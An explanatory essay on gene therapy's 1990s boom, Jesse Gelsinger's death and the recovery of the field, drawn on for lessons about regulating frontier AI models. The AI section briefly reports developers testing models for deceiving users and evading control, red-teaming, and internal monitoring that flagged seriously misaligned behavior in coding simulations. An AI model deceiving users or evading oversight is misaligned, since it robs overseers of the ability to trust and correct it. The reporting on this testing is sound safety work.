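# What gene therapy's boom, fatal setback and recovery suggest for AI safety regulation

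## How gene therapy trials and frontier AI releases are overseen

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells or editing the genes already there. Researchers first tried transferring genes into people in 1989, and the field grew quickly through the 1990s. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Years of distrust and reform followed before gene therapies reached the American market.

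Legislators and regulators are now writing safety rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. They face some of the same difficulties as the people who oversaw gene therapy in 1999. The people who want to move ahead have most of the expertise, and no test beforehand can reveal everything that will happen once the technology reaches the public. It is harder to judge whether the same remedies would work, and doing so requires some knowledge of both systems.

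### What a gene therapy does

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes tell a cell how to make a particular protein. A fault in one gene can leave the body without a protein it needs. Amy Patterson ran the biotechnology office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* (Patterson, 2000), she told a Senate subcommittee that researchers could supply a working copy of the faulty gene, repair the faulty one in place, or add a gene that provides a missing function or regulates other genes.

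Genetic material needs a carrier, called a vector, to get into cells. Most vectors are viruses, because a virus can already enter human cells and leave genes there. Researchers first disable the virus, for example by deleting genes it needs to multiply, and then add the gene they want to deliver.

The immune system reacts even to a virus that cannot multiply, though usually mildly. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that other participants in the Pennsylvania trial had passing fevers, muscle aches and abnormal blood tests. Gelsinger's reaction killed him. The researchers had infused a large dose of altered adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause some common colds, into the artery that feeds the liver. A later NIH report suggested that the virus quickly filled the available receptors in the liver, the points where it attaches to cells, and spilled into the bloodstream and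 other organs. The immune system then responded throughout his body. Inflammation spread, blood clotted inside the vessels, and his lungs and other organs failed. The previous participant had received the same dose relative to body weight without any life-threatening effect, so one person's tolerance did not reliably predict another's.

Documents from the period often say "gene transfer" instead of "gene therapy". Patterson preferred that term until researchers had better evidence that the technique helped patients. More than 4,000 people had taken part in studies by February 2000, but 89 percent of the 372 trials registered with the NIH were at the earliest stage of human testing.

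### The path of a trial in the late 1990s

Each trial had a sponsor, the company, university or individual researcher legally responsible for it. The sponsor first tested the treatment in animals to learn whether it worked at all and what doses seemed safe. Whether to abandon the project at this stage was largely the sponsor's decision. Federal reviewers examined the results when the sponsor asked to begin testing the treatment in people.

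That request went to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines in the United States, as an Investigational New Drug application. It contained the animal results, details of how the sponsor made the product, any earlier human data, and the consent form for volunteers. The FDA had 30 days to review it. If the agency saw an unacceptable risk, then or at any time during the trial, it could impose a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing. It used this power in January 2000, after inspecting the Pennsylvania institute behind Gelsinger's trial and finding serious failures of monitoring. The FDA (2000) put the institute's studies under eight applications on hold in a single letter, effective the same day.

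Two local committees also had to approve a trial. Before the research began, an institutional review board (IRB) reviewed the risks to volunteers and what the researchers told them. An institutional biosafety committee checked that the hospital or university handled engineered genetic material safely and followed the NIH's guidelines. Either committee could keep a trial from opening at its own institution, but not at others, and an IRB could later suspend its approval.

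Gene therapy then had a review step that ordinary drugs did not. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a panel of scientists and lay members that advised the NIH, discussed new kinds of trial in public. By the late 1990s it could criticize a trial but no longer approve or reject one. Its discussions could also come too late, because it met four times a year while the FDA's review period was 30 days. Patterson acknowledged that researchers had treated patients in some novel trials before the RAC discussed them publicly.

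Once the reviews were done, the trial could start. A phase I trial is the first test of a treatment in people and is meant to find a safe dose. Researchers usually treat a few volunteers at a low dose, watch them, and give the next few a higher one. The Pennsylvania protocol provided for six dose levels, with three or four people at each. Sponsors knew that harm was likely as doses rose, because many phase I trials looked for the highest dose people could tolerate, which could be found only by approaching a dose they could not. Volunteers in such a trial should not expect to get better. The investigators could stop the trial, the IRB could suspend it, and the FDA could put it on hold.

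Phase II trials enroll a larger and more varied group of people to see whether the treatment appears to work and to keep checking its safety. Phase III trials measure the benefit properly, usually by comparing the treatment with an existing one or a placebo. The same people and bodies could stop a trial during these phases. A sponsor with good results then had to apply to the FDA for permission to sell the product. Only three of the 372 registered gene therapy trials had reached phase III.

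### Why gene therapy had two federal overseers

Gene therapy trials went through four bodies, while most new drugs went through only the FDA and an IRB. *Oversight of Gene Therapy*, a position paper from the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the industry's trade association, pointed this out with some impatience. The extra oversight had partly historical origins. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to splice DNA from humans and other species into bacteria, and they worried enough about infection and environmental damage to halt some of their own experiments. They called for a national body to oversee the work publicly, and the NIH set up the RAC in 1974. When treating patients with the same techniques became a realistic prospect in the 1980s, the NIH expanded the existing committee's role to cover it.

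There were also substantive reasons for the RAC's public review. Patterson listed hazards that went beyond the individual patient. An inserted gene might reach sperm or egg cells and pass to children, and a disabled virus might keep some ability to cause disease and infect people close to the patient. Some people might also want to use the technology for enhancement, such as making children taller. A confidential review of one product is poorly suited to settling such questions. The law required the FDA to keep its reviews confidential, whereas anyone could attend a RAC discussion or ask the NIH for a copy of a proposed trial.

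Congress had given the FDA power over every gene therapy trial, whoever paid for it, while the NIH's authority came from its funding. The NIH's guidelines covered researchers it funded and anyone working at an institution that took NIH support for recombinant DNA research. It could punish a breach by cutting off funds or by requiring prior approval of an institution's future projects. A company working wholly outside that system could ignore the guidelines, although many companies followed them voluntarily. The Biotechnology Industry Organization had an interest in stressing these limits, since its members were resisting an NIH plan to make more safety reports public, but its account of the basic division of powers agrees with Patterson's.

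### How a frontier model reaches the public

Developers, the companies that train and release frontier models, first train a model to predict a very large body of text and other data. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A second round of training, often by rewarding successful answers, teaches the model to reason through problems, follow instructions and refuse some requests. No American agency has to approve any of this training before it begins.

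A developer's own staff are often among the first to use a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, which accompanied the company's September 2026 model, describes a simulation built on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for seriously misaligned behavior as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI also runs a monitoring system on internal use and built a similar one for customers' use. Internal use is therefore a separate stage of exposure, in which a model does real work before outsiders can try it.

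Testing overlaps with this period. Developers measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and they look for signs that it deceives users or evades control. They also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic combined its own evaluations and red-teaming with adversarial testing by outsiders, a company executive said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, later tested the updated Fable 5.1.

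The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release, under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington policy institute CSIS. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government 30 days' access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The scheme is not a licensing system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

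Many of the most capable models then go to a limited group. In a staged release, developers open a model to successively larger groups with checks in between, but practice varies a good deal. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to businesses first so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. The head start was short, as OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, promised all paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days."

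General release makes the model available to anyone with an account and lets other companies build it into their products. The developer can still control a model that runs on its own computers. Fable 5, for example, launched with a system that sent certain risky requests to a less capable model. But anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so its developer cannot take it back or count on its safeguards staying in place.

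An AI model can also change after release. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observed that developers were changing their models' weights almost every week, sometimes to add features and sometimes to make minor repairs. He concluded that governments should regulate the company and its practices, because "the model" is too unstable to build rules around. Developers test larger updates again. Anthropic, for example, ran new evaluations on Fable 5.1 and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It is much less settled how much testing the small weekly changes need, and a regulator who borrows from medicine will face that question early.

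The developer can stop this process at any step. The extent of the government's power is less clear. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to both forms of the model. CSIS describes an order that barred people who were not US citizens, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the public lost access altogether. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request and did not release it more widely until July. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, views these events as a licensing system without a law behind it. The events show that officials can delay or interrupt a release, but not what standard a model has to meet. Outsiders could not easily find out, because the White House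 had not published its voluntary testing framework by mid-October, although it completed the framework in August (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give the federal government explicit power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Several public bodies now have a role in overseeing frontier AI. At the US federal level they include CAISI, the Department of Commerce and the National Security Agency, which leads work on classified tests of models' cyber abilities. California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025 and New York followed that December, according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General have roles under the state's law, and New York is placing an oversight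 office in its Department of Financial Services. In the European Union, the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models but cannot forbid their release.

Gene therapy in 1999 looks well governed compared with this arrangement. One agency had clear legal power to stop a trial, a second held public discussions, and local committees reviewed every protocol. All of them had examined the Pennsylvania trial in which Gelsinger died, and all had let it proceed. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* records that his death led the NIH to appoint a working group on its own oversight. This began a much longer effort to repair the system.

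## The boom in gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

### Publicity and money before results

The FDA first approved a gene therapy experiment in 1990, according to *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, a teaching case on Gelsinger's trial. In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already tried to alter the bone marrow cells of two patients in Jerusalem and Italy, after his university's ethics committee told him not to. The attempt failed, and he went without research funding for years, as the author Matthew Cobb recounts in the Science History Institute's podcast *Gene Therapy's Dark Ages* (2025).

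The patient in the 1990 trial was Ashanthi DeSilva, a young girl with a faulty gene that severely weakened her immune system. She did well, newspapers and magazines announced a breakthrough, and French Anderson, the physician behind the trial, became famous. However, her health was weak evidence for gene therapy because she was also taking injections of the enzyme her body lacked, which already helped to manage the disease. The RAC had made these injections a condition of approving the trial, and no one could separate their effect from that of the new genes.

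Drug companies invested anyway. Chiron bought the gene therapy company Viagene, and Bristol-Myers and Merck put large sums into two others, according to Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?* Doris Zallen, a member of the RAC, complained to the magazine that private money was already drawing the field away from rare genetic disorders.

Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, wanted to know whether the roughly $200 million a year his agency spent on research related to gene therapy was well spent. Industry was spending even more. He appointed a panel led by two physicians, Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, which reported in December 1995. By then the RAC had approved 106 protocols and 597 people had taken part. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) concluded that none of those protocols had definitively helped patients and that "significant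 problems remain in all basic aspects of gene therapy."

Two of those problems are directly relevant to what happened at Penn. Every available vector had shortcomings, and researchers did not understand the body's response to them well enough. In cystic fibrosis trials, for example, they had underestimated how strongly patients would react to adenoviruses. The panel also judged that most of the human studies had controls too poor or measures of success too vague to yield useful basic information, so later teams learned very little from trials that failed.

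Orkin and Motulsky blamed scientists and their sponsors for overselling their results. They feared that patients would neglect ordinary treatment while waiting for a cure, and that companies would use premature trials to attract investors. Industry researchers disliked the report's tone, according to Brown's *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*. Yet the panel did not ask anyone to stop testing gene therapy in people. It thought some human studies were necessary, partly because researchers could not reliably predict from animals how a person would respond to a viral vector.

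By February 2000 the number of gene therapy trials had more than tripled, to 372, and the number of participants had risen more than sixfold. Most of this growth was in phase I trials, so evidence of benefit remained scarce. About a quarter of the trials used adenoviruses.

### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

In the month the panel reported, the RAC approved the protocol for the trial in which Gelsinger would die, despite the doubts of several members. The trial concerned a deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and too much of it poisons the brain. The disorder affects between one in 40,000 and one in 80,000 people. Newborn boys with no working enzyme fall into a coma within days, and only about half of the babies born with the disorder reach the age of five without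 a liver transplant. Raper, Yudkoff and colleagues (2002), in *A Pilot Study of In Vivo Liver-Directed Gene Transfer*, noted that rates of death and illness from these comas remained high despite the available treatment.

OTC deficiency looked like a good first target for gene therapy in the liver. Patients' livers are usually normal apart from this one gene, and a transplant corrects the disorder, so a working copy of the gene in enough liver cells might do the same. James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, developed the vector and was the trial's sponsor. He also held shares in Genovo, a company that helped fund the work. His two main colleagues were Mark Batshaw, a pediatrician who had pioneered the standard drug and diet treatment, and Steven Raper, the surgeon in charge of the volunteers in the hospital.

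The team first planned to treat dying newborns. It chose adults with mild disease instead because it doubted that the parents of a dying baby could consent freely, and because harm from the vector would have been hard to distinguish from harm from the disease. Some RAC members objected that this exposed fairly healthy people to an unknown risk. Wilson (2009), in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, questioned the choice himself, though he noted that starting with sick children would have raised its own ethical problems.

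RAC members also worried about infusing large amounts of virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead, and the RAC approved the trial on that understanding. The FDA then asked the researchers to return to the liver infusion, reasoning that the virus would travel there anyway and that a direct route might keep it out of other organs. Steinbrook reports that no one told the RAC about this change.

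The trial had six dose levels, each roughly three times the one before, rising from 2 × 10⁹ to 6 × 10¹¹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight, a 300-fold increase. The team planned to watch each group for three weeks before starting the next, according to the trial's entry in CDEK, a database of clinical trials. FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) quotes the protocol's stopping rule. The team graded harmful reactions by severity, counting grades I and II as mild and grades III and IV as significant. If two volunteers had Grade II reactions, the team had to pause until the FDA and the review boards of both hospitals accepted an explanation. The team also had to halt the trial after a single reaction of Grade III or higher.

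The first volunteer received the vector on April 7, 1997. The team treated only 18 people in the next two and a half years, partly because it had to review safety between doses and partly because few people with such a rare disease were both eligible and willing.

### Gelsinger's treatment and death

Jesse Gelsinger lived in Tucson, Arizona, and had a partial form of the deficiency. Only some of his cells carried a working OTC gene. He controlled the disease with a low-protein diet and more than 30 pills a day, but in December 1998 his ammonia rose so high that he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator. A new drug then brought his ammonia down to normal. His father, Paul Gelsinger, told the Science History Institute that Jesse put on 40 pounds in the next four months and was "doing great." Jesse did not expect the trial to benefit him, but he wanted to help babies born with the severe form.

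Gelsinger flew to Philadelphia alone in September 1999. Tests before the infusion showed that his ammonia was above normal again, but the doctors believed they could manage it with intravenous medicines, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death* reported soon afterwards. On September 13 they threaded a catheter from his groin to the artery that feeds the liver and infused 3.8 × 10¹³ particles of the vector over two hours. He was the second person to receive the highest dose.

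About 18 hours later he was confused and his skin had yellowed. None of the first 17 volunteers had shown either sign, according to the case report, *Fatal systemic inflammatory response syndrome in a ornithine transcarbamylase deficient patient* (2003). His ammonia level rose, he fell into a coma, and his blood clotted abnormally. These problems eased within two days, but on the third day his lungs began to fail, followed by other organs. He died on September 17, 98 hours after the infusion, when his family agreed to end life support.

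The autopsy and later tests showed that an immune reaction to the vector had killed him. His blood contained high levels of interleukin-6 and interleukin-10, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, and the vector had reached his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow. Investigators ruled out contamination of the batch.

Researchers never learned why Gelsinger reacted so much worse than the 19-year-old woman who had received the same dose before him. Wilson suggested that Gelsinger might have had an inherited tendency, or that an earlier infection with a natural adenovirus might have primed his immune system. Gelsinger had more antibodies against the vector than the woman did, but in tests on mice and monkeys, existing antibodies did not make nearly as large a difference.

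### What the FDA found

FDA inspectors examined the institute's records from November 30, 1999 to January 19, 2000. The agency set out detailed charges that autumn in its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), and revised them in 2002 after Wilson replied. The two sides eventually agreed on most of what had happened and argued mainly about what it meant.

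Gelsinger's eligibility is a good example. The protocol admitted only people with less than 70 micromoles of ammonia per liter of blood plasma (15 to 35 is normal). The FDA recorded that one volunteer's level was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. It blacked out the volunteer's name, but Wilson's account identifies him as Gelsinger. Wilson answered that ammonia swings widely in people with this disorder, that the protocol did not say when the level had to be under 70, and that the doctors did not consider the excess medically important. This is not a strong answer, because the protocol required ammonia tests three days and one day before the infusion, and there was little reason to require them if the results did not count. Wilson also conceded that the protocol did not allow for a doctor's judgment about which readings mattered.

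Gelsinger was also the second volunteer in his group, although the FDA had asked in December 1996 that each group include no more than one man and that he always go third. Wilson wrote the request down and promised to add it to the protocol. The FDA considered male volunteers more fragile because the OTC gene lies on the X chromosome and women usually have a second, working copy.

The most serious charge concerned the stopping rule. All four people in the fourth dose group had developed Grade III rises in liver enzymes, proteins that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged, but the team did not halt the trial as the protocol required. The FDA listed five cases of Grade III reactions, some of them fevers, that it could explain only by the vector. Its 2002 notice based this charge on two people with raised liver enzymes, which the protocol had specifically named as grounds for stopping.

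The FDA also bears some responsibility. It acknowledged that Wilson had discussed certain Grade III reactions with the agency and that it had let him enroll another person each time. The institute had talked with the agency before every earlier dose increase, but before the move to the fifth level it only sent a written report. In University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy Responds to FDA* (2000), Penn admitted that it had reported two volunteers' liver results in January 1999, when they were due the previous October and November. It added that the FDA had those results for more than six months before approving the sixth dose level in August 1999. At a public meeting that December, Paul Gelsinger asked FDA officials why they had not stopped the trial.

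Penn's review board had less chance to do so, because Wilson's reports to it were wrong. In August 1998 he reported no significant toxicity from the treatment, though less than two months earlier one volunteer's liver enzymes had reached 5.5 and 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. He repeated the claim on August 9, 1999, and added that all participants "have remained well." Gelsinger received his infusion five weeks later. Wilson replied to the FDA that the 1999 report contained the corrected figures for earlier volunteers. The FDA answered that the board had by then relied on misleading figures for a year while deciding whether the doses should keep rising.

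The team also held back animal results. In October 1998, during work for a separate cancer trial, it gave three monkeys very high doses of adenovirus, and two became so ill that the researchers killed them. Team members decided that the findings added nothing to what the FDA already knew and planned to include them in the next annual report. The FDA learned of the findings only after Gelsinger's death and disagreed with the team's judgment. Wilson later accepted that any data that might affect a trial should go to regulators and volunteers promptly.

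Finally, the protocol kept changing, with as many as 54 alterations in a single revision. The researchers raised the ammonia limit from 50 to 70 and dropped a rule that excluded people with a history of liver disease, but left both changes out of the list of modifications they gave reviewers. They never sent the fourth version to the FDA. The looser ammonia limit helps explain how people working on the same trial could disagree about its rules, but not why Gelsinger was admitted, since his readings before the infusion exceeded both limits.

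Wilson attributed much of this to a lack of staff. A quality team of at most seven people covered manufacturing, animal studies and patient care for up to seven clinical programs, and a single research nurse might oversee three trials. He called the violations "inexcusable" and accepted responsibility, but denied that anyone had meant to mislead. The FDA accused him of breaking the rules repeatedly and deliberately, but no hearing or court ever decided whether the violations were deliberate.

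### Whether the researchers could have foreseen it

Penn argued that the violations did not kill Gelsinger. Richard Tannen, a senior vice dean of the medical school, admitted that "there were breaches" but did not believe that any of the FDA's concerns had led to the death, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported in *Penn denies major lapses in gene study* (2000). In October 2003, the university still maintained that the death was "simply not foreseeable" given the best scientific information of the time. Paul Gelsinger came to believe the opposite, writing in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the researchers' data "was screaming at them to stop."

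The team relied on animal tests to choose its doses. It had used three generations of the vector, each with further changes to the virus's genes, and the volunteers received the third.

| Animals | Vector | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkeys, before the trial | First generation | About 17 times Gelsinger's | Severe liver damage and a clotting disorder; animals died or had to be killed |
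| Baboons, before the trial | Third generation | The trial's lowest and highest doses | Minor, temporary abnormalities in laboratory tests |
| Two rhesus monkeys, October 1998 | First and second generation | About 17 times Gelsinger's | Severe clotting disorder; researchers killed both within five days |
| One rhesus monkey, October 1998 | Third generation | About 17 times Gelsinger's | Survived with low platelets and bleeding under the skin |

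The monkeys died at about 1 × 10¹³ particles per kilogram, and Gelsinger received 6 × 10¹¹, which gives the factor of 17. Steinbrook adds that monkeys given a dose like his had only minor liver damage. These results give Penn considerable support, because animals tolerated the trial's top dose and the only monkey to receive the trial's own vector at a far higher dose survived. Penn called that monkey's illness mild, but the FDA wrote that it developed symptoms of disseminated intravascular coagulation, the widespread clotting that Gelsinger also suffered.

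However, Wilson explained that the team believed its safety margin was between 100 and 1,000, rather than 17, because the third-generation vector had seemed much less toxic in mice. The larger margin depended on the assumption that removing more of the virus's genes would make it safer. Wilson now thinks that Gelsinger's immune system was reacting to the virus's protein shell, which all three generations shared. If he is right, the new design gave little or no protection against that reaction, and the deaths of monkeys given the older versions were more relevant than the team supposed.

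Reactions in the human volunteers had also been a warning. If the doses rose in the even steps that Wilson describes, the fourth group received about 6 × 10¹⁰ particles per kilogram, a tenth of Gelsinger's dose. All four members had liver reactions that the protocol classed as significant, whereas baboons had shown only minor changes at ten times the group's dose. The comparison is rough, because the published descriptions of the animals do not use the same grading scale and the volunteers recovered. Still, it suggests that people were more sensitive than the animals, in which case a safety margin calculated from monkeys was overstated.

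None of this pointed to the specific reaction that killed him. The earlier volunteers had all recovered, including the woman who received the same dose. The research team concluded in 2003 that toxicity from these vectors rises steeply with dose and varies widely between people, and that animal studies are a limited guide to either. This reasonably explains why no one predicted the death. But strict stopping rules exist for this kind of toxicity, because researchers cannot know how close the next dose is to a dangerous one. The NIH panel had also published its warning about human reactions to adenoviruses more than a year before the first volunteer received the vector.

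It is uncertain whether following the rules would have saved Gelsinger. Had the doctors enforced the ammonia limit, he would not have received the vector on September 13, but they might have given it to him later, once his level fell. Penn argued that no evidence connected his ammonia to his death, and noted that the FDA had never asserted a connection. Halting the trial after the first Grade III reaction would have forced a discussion of the liver results, though the FDA might well have let it resume, as it had allowed further enrollment before. If the researchers had fully and promptly disclosed what happened to the monkeys and the liver reactions in patients, the FDA, the review boards or Gelsinger himself might have decided differently. Penn's defense is convincing about the immune reaction, since the researchers could not have known that he would die. It is much less convincing about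 the decision to give him the infusion, because they knew that their own protocol required them to stop.

### The shutdown, the lawsuit and the settlements

The researchers halted the OTC trial themselves when Gelsinger died. On January 21, 2000, the FDA ordered the institute to stop its other work in people, which included five active trials for conditions such as cystic fibrosis, muscular dystrophy and breast cancer, according to University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *University's Statement in Response to FDA Action* (2000). The FDA had inspected only the OTC trial, but it reasoned that the others probably had the same weak oversight. Before any could restart, the institute had to explain who was responsible for monitoring each study and check every one for violations.

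Penn at first wanted to reopen the program. On March 3 the FDA rejected its explanations in a 20-page warning letter and kept the order in force, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000). In April an outside panel appointed by Penn's president declined to judge between the university and the FDA, according to University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000). The panel concluded that Penn would have to spend far more on compliance to run such trials on its own, and questioned whether it needed a whole institute for gene therapy. Penn announced in May that the institute would stop testing treatments in people. In July the FDA issued a second warning, about the animal experiments that the institute had used to justify human trials, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA*. The institute closed in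 2002.

Jesse Gelsinger's family at first defended the doctors. His father, Paul Gelsinger, changed his mind at the RAC's public meeting in December 1999, where he concluded that the researchers had kept important facts from him and his son. The family sued the university, the researchers and others in September 2000, alleging that Penn had played down the risks and should have rejected Jesse as a volunteer, CBS News reported. The two sides settled that November, before any jury heard the evidence, and did not disclose the terms. The speed of the settlement persuaded Paul Gelsinger that the defendants badly wanted to end the case.

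The federal case took much longer, ending in a settlement in February 2005. The Justice Department had accused Penn, Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where Batshaw worked, and the three lead researchers of violating the False Claims Act, which punishes people who obtain federal money through false statements. It alleged that they misrepresented the trial's results to the NIH, the FDA and the review boards, and failed to obtain proper consent. Penn paid $517,496 and Children's National paid $514,622, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The institutions and researchers did not admit the allegations and maintained that they had acted lawfully.

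Wilson faced the heaviest restrictions because he had been the sponsor. He could not sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years, and his participation in human research was restricted until February 2010. He had to complete training and then three years of supervised work, on one study at a time. A special monitor would oversee any of his animal research that might affect the safety of people in a trial. This requirement was clearly a response to the failure to report what had happened to the monkeys. In return, the FDA dropped its case to disqualify Wilson from clinical research. Batshaw and Raper accepted three years of training and supervision.

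Wilson had not worked with human volunteers since January 2000, so he was excluded or restricted for about ten years in all, though he continued to run a laboratory at Penn. The settlement also required him to lecture and write about the lessons of the trial, and in 2009 he told a reporter of his "tremendous regrets." By then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009), his laboratory was focusing on basic test-tube and animal studies that he said researchers should have done a decade earlier.

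## Whether the reforms brought gene therapy back

Trial counts do not fit the claim, common in popular histories, that Gelsinger's death stopped gene therapy for about ten years. Live Science's *Science history* (2025) made the claim in its headline, and PLOS Blogs' *Gene Therapy Update* (2019) described the field as halted. If stricter oversight then restored trust and brought the field back, that would be a strong argument for similar rules in AI, because developers could expect to gain from them too. But both histories credit better viruses with the recovery.

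### How to tell the explanations apart

Gene therapy may have recovered because oversight reassured patients, hospitals and review boards, or because better vectors produced treatments that worked. Families with no other hope may have kept pressing for trials, and investors may have returned once they saw a chance of profit. These explanations could all be partly true, but they predict different things.

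If oversight revived the field, the number of trials should have fallen after 1999 and picked up within a few years of the reforms. The rise should have been strongest in the United States, where the reforms applied, and should have included trials of old vectors as well as new ones. If new vectors mattered most, the successes should cluster in treatments that used them, regardless of country.

It is harder to tell whether investment caused the recovery, because investment funds research but also follows good results. It counts as a separate cause only if it returned before the good results did. Patient demand better explains why the field kept going than why it recovered, since people with fatal diseases wanted a treatment as much in 2001 as in 2013.

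### New trials before and after 1999

The best long series on yearly trial approvals comes from a worldwide database that researchers set up in 1997 and publish through the Journal of Gene Medicine. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) used it to count the trials that regulators approved each year. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) extended the count to 2015. A review, *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2023* (2024), extended it to March 2023, by which time the total had reached 3,900. The Rett Syndrome Research Trust, a patient charity, summarized the review's yearly trend in *3900 Trials and Counting* (2025).

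| Year | New trials worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | 65 a year on average | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 1999 | 113 | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 2000 | 94 | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 2001 | 96 | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 2002 | 76 | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 2003 | 53 | Edelstein and colleagues |
| 2008 | 120 | Hanna and colleagues |
| 2015 | 163 | Hanna and colleagues |
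| 2020 | 246 | RSRT |

Gene therapy trials slowed after Gelsinger's death but did not stop. New trials fell by 17 percent in the following year and by about half by 2003. Even so, an average of 80 new trials a year began from 2000 to 2003, more than in the four years before 1999. Two-thirds of the trials in the database were American, so a complete halt in the United States would have caused a far steeper drop.

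The figure for 2003 is probably too low, because Edelstein and colleagues closed their count in January 2004, before late reports reached the database. Its total for 1999, for example, later rose from 113 to 117. The number also fell in 2003 because several regulators paused trials after children in a French trial developed a leukemia-like illness in 2002. From 1999 to 2012, researchers started about 100 trials a year, according to RSRT.

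A second dip came between 2009 and 2012, and Hanna and colleagues blame both dips on reports of harm to patients. The 2008 financial crisis is at least as plausible a cause of the second. A study of the European trial register, *Clinical development of gene- and cell-based therapies*, found a similar pattern, with a peak between 2007 and 2009 and a decline towards 2014. The comparison is rough because that register leaves out phase I trials and mixes gene therapies with cell therapies. Neither series shows what we would expect if the reforms had restored trust, which is a trough just after 1999 and a steady climb once they were in place. The sustained rise began around 2013.

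A weaker version of the claim, that gene therapy was making little progress in helping patients in the early 2000s, holds up better. A count of new trials does not measure how many people enrolled or whether anyone got better, and most of these trials were small and early. In January 2004 only 24 of 918 trials were in phase III or in a combined phase II and III. Edelstein and colleagues found lasting benefit in just one group of diseases, the severe inherited immune deficiencies. Trials for about twenty other single-gene disorders had mostly produced a temporary effect and no obvious improvement. But Gelsinger's death cannot have caused this lack of results, which came before it. In 1995 the NIH's panel could not find a single protocol that had definitively helped patients.

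The recent boom is also less American than the earlier one. The United States accounted for 67 percent of all trials up to 2015 but 53 percent of those up to early 2023, while China's share rose from 2 to 17 percent. This implies that China added more trials than the United States in those seven years. Reforms at the NIH and American universities can hardly explain growth in Chinese hospitals. The comparison is rough, because the database counts multinational trials separately and may have added older Chinese trials late. RSRT also cautions that many Chinese trials never report results.

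### Approvals and the return of investors

The first gene therapy listed in Citeline's *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026) is Gendicine, a treatment for head and neck cancer that China approved in 2004. China approved a second in 2005, which used a modified adenovirus, from the same family as the virus that killed Gelsinger. Western regulators took longer. The European Union approved Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, in 2012, and the FDA approved Imlygic, a modified virus that attacks melanoma, in 2015. Many histories omit Imlygic and date the first American approval to 2017, when the FDA approved Kymriah, which treats leukemia with the patient's own altered immune cells, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness.

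By Citeline's count, regulators around the world had approved 46 gene therapies by July 2026, including cells altered outside the body. Of the 45 products Citeline names, regulators approved six before 2017, seven from 2017 to 2020, 15 from 2021 to 2023, and 17 from 2024 to the middle of 2026. The list omits Glybera. Other counts are smaller because they use narrower definitions. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*, a collection of the trade publication's reporting, reports a dozen FDA-approved gene therapies for inherited diseases.

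Approvals also depend on how much evidence a regulator demands and how rare the disease is. European regulators, for example, approved Glybera under "exceptional circumstances", a procedure for diseases too rare to allow complete data. France's health authority then declined to recommend it because the clinical benefit was insufficient, and German officials could not quantify any added benefit. The manufacturer wanted about €1.1 million per patient.

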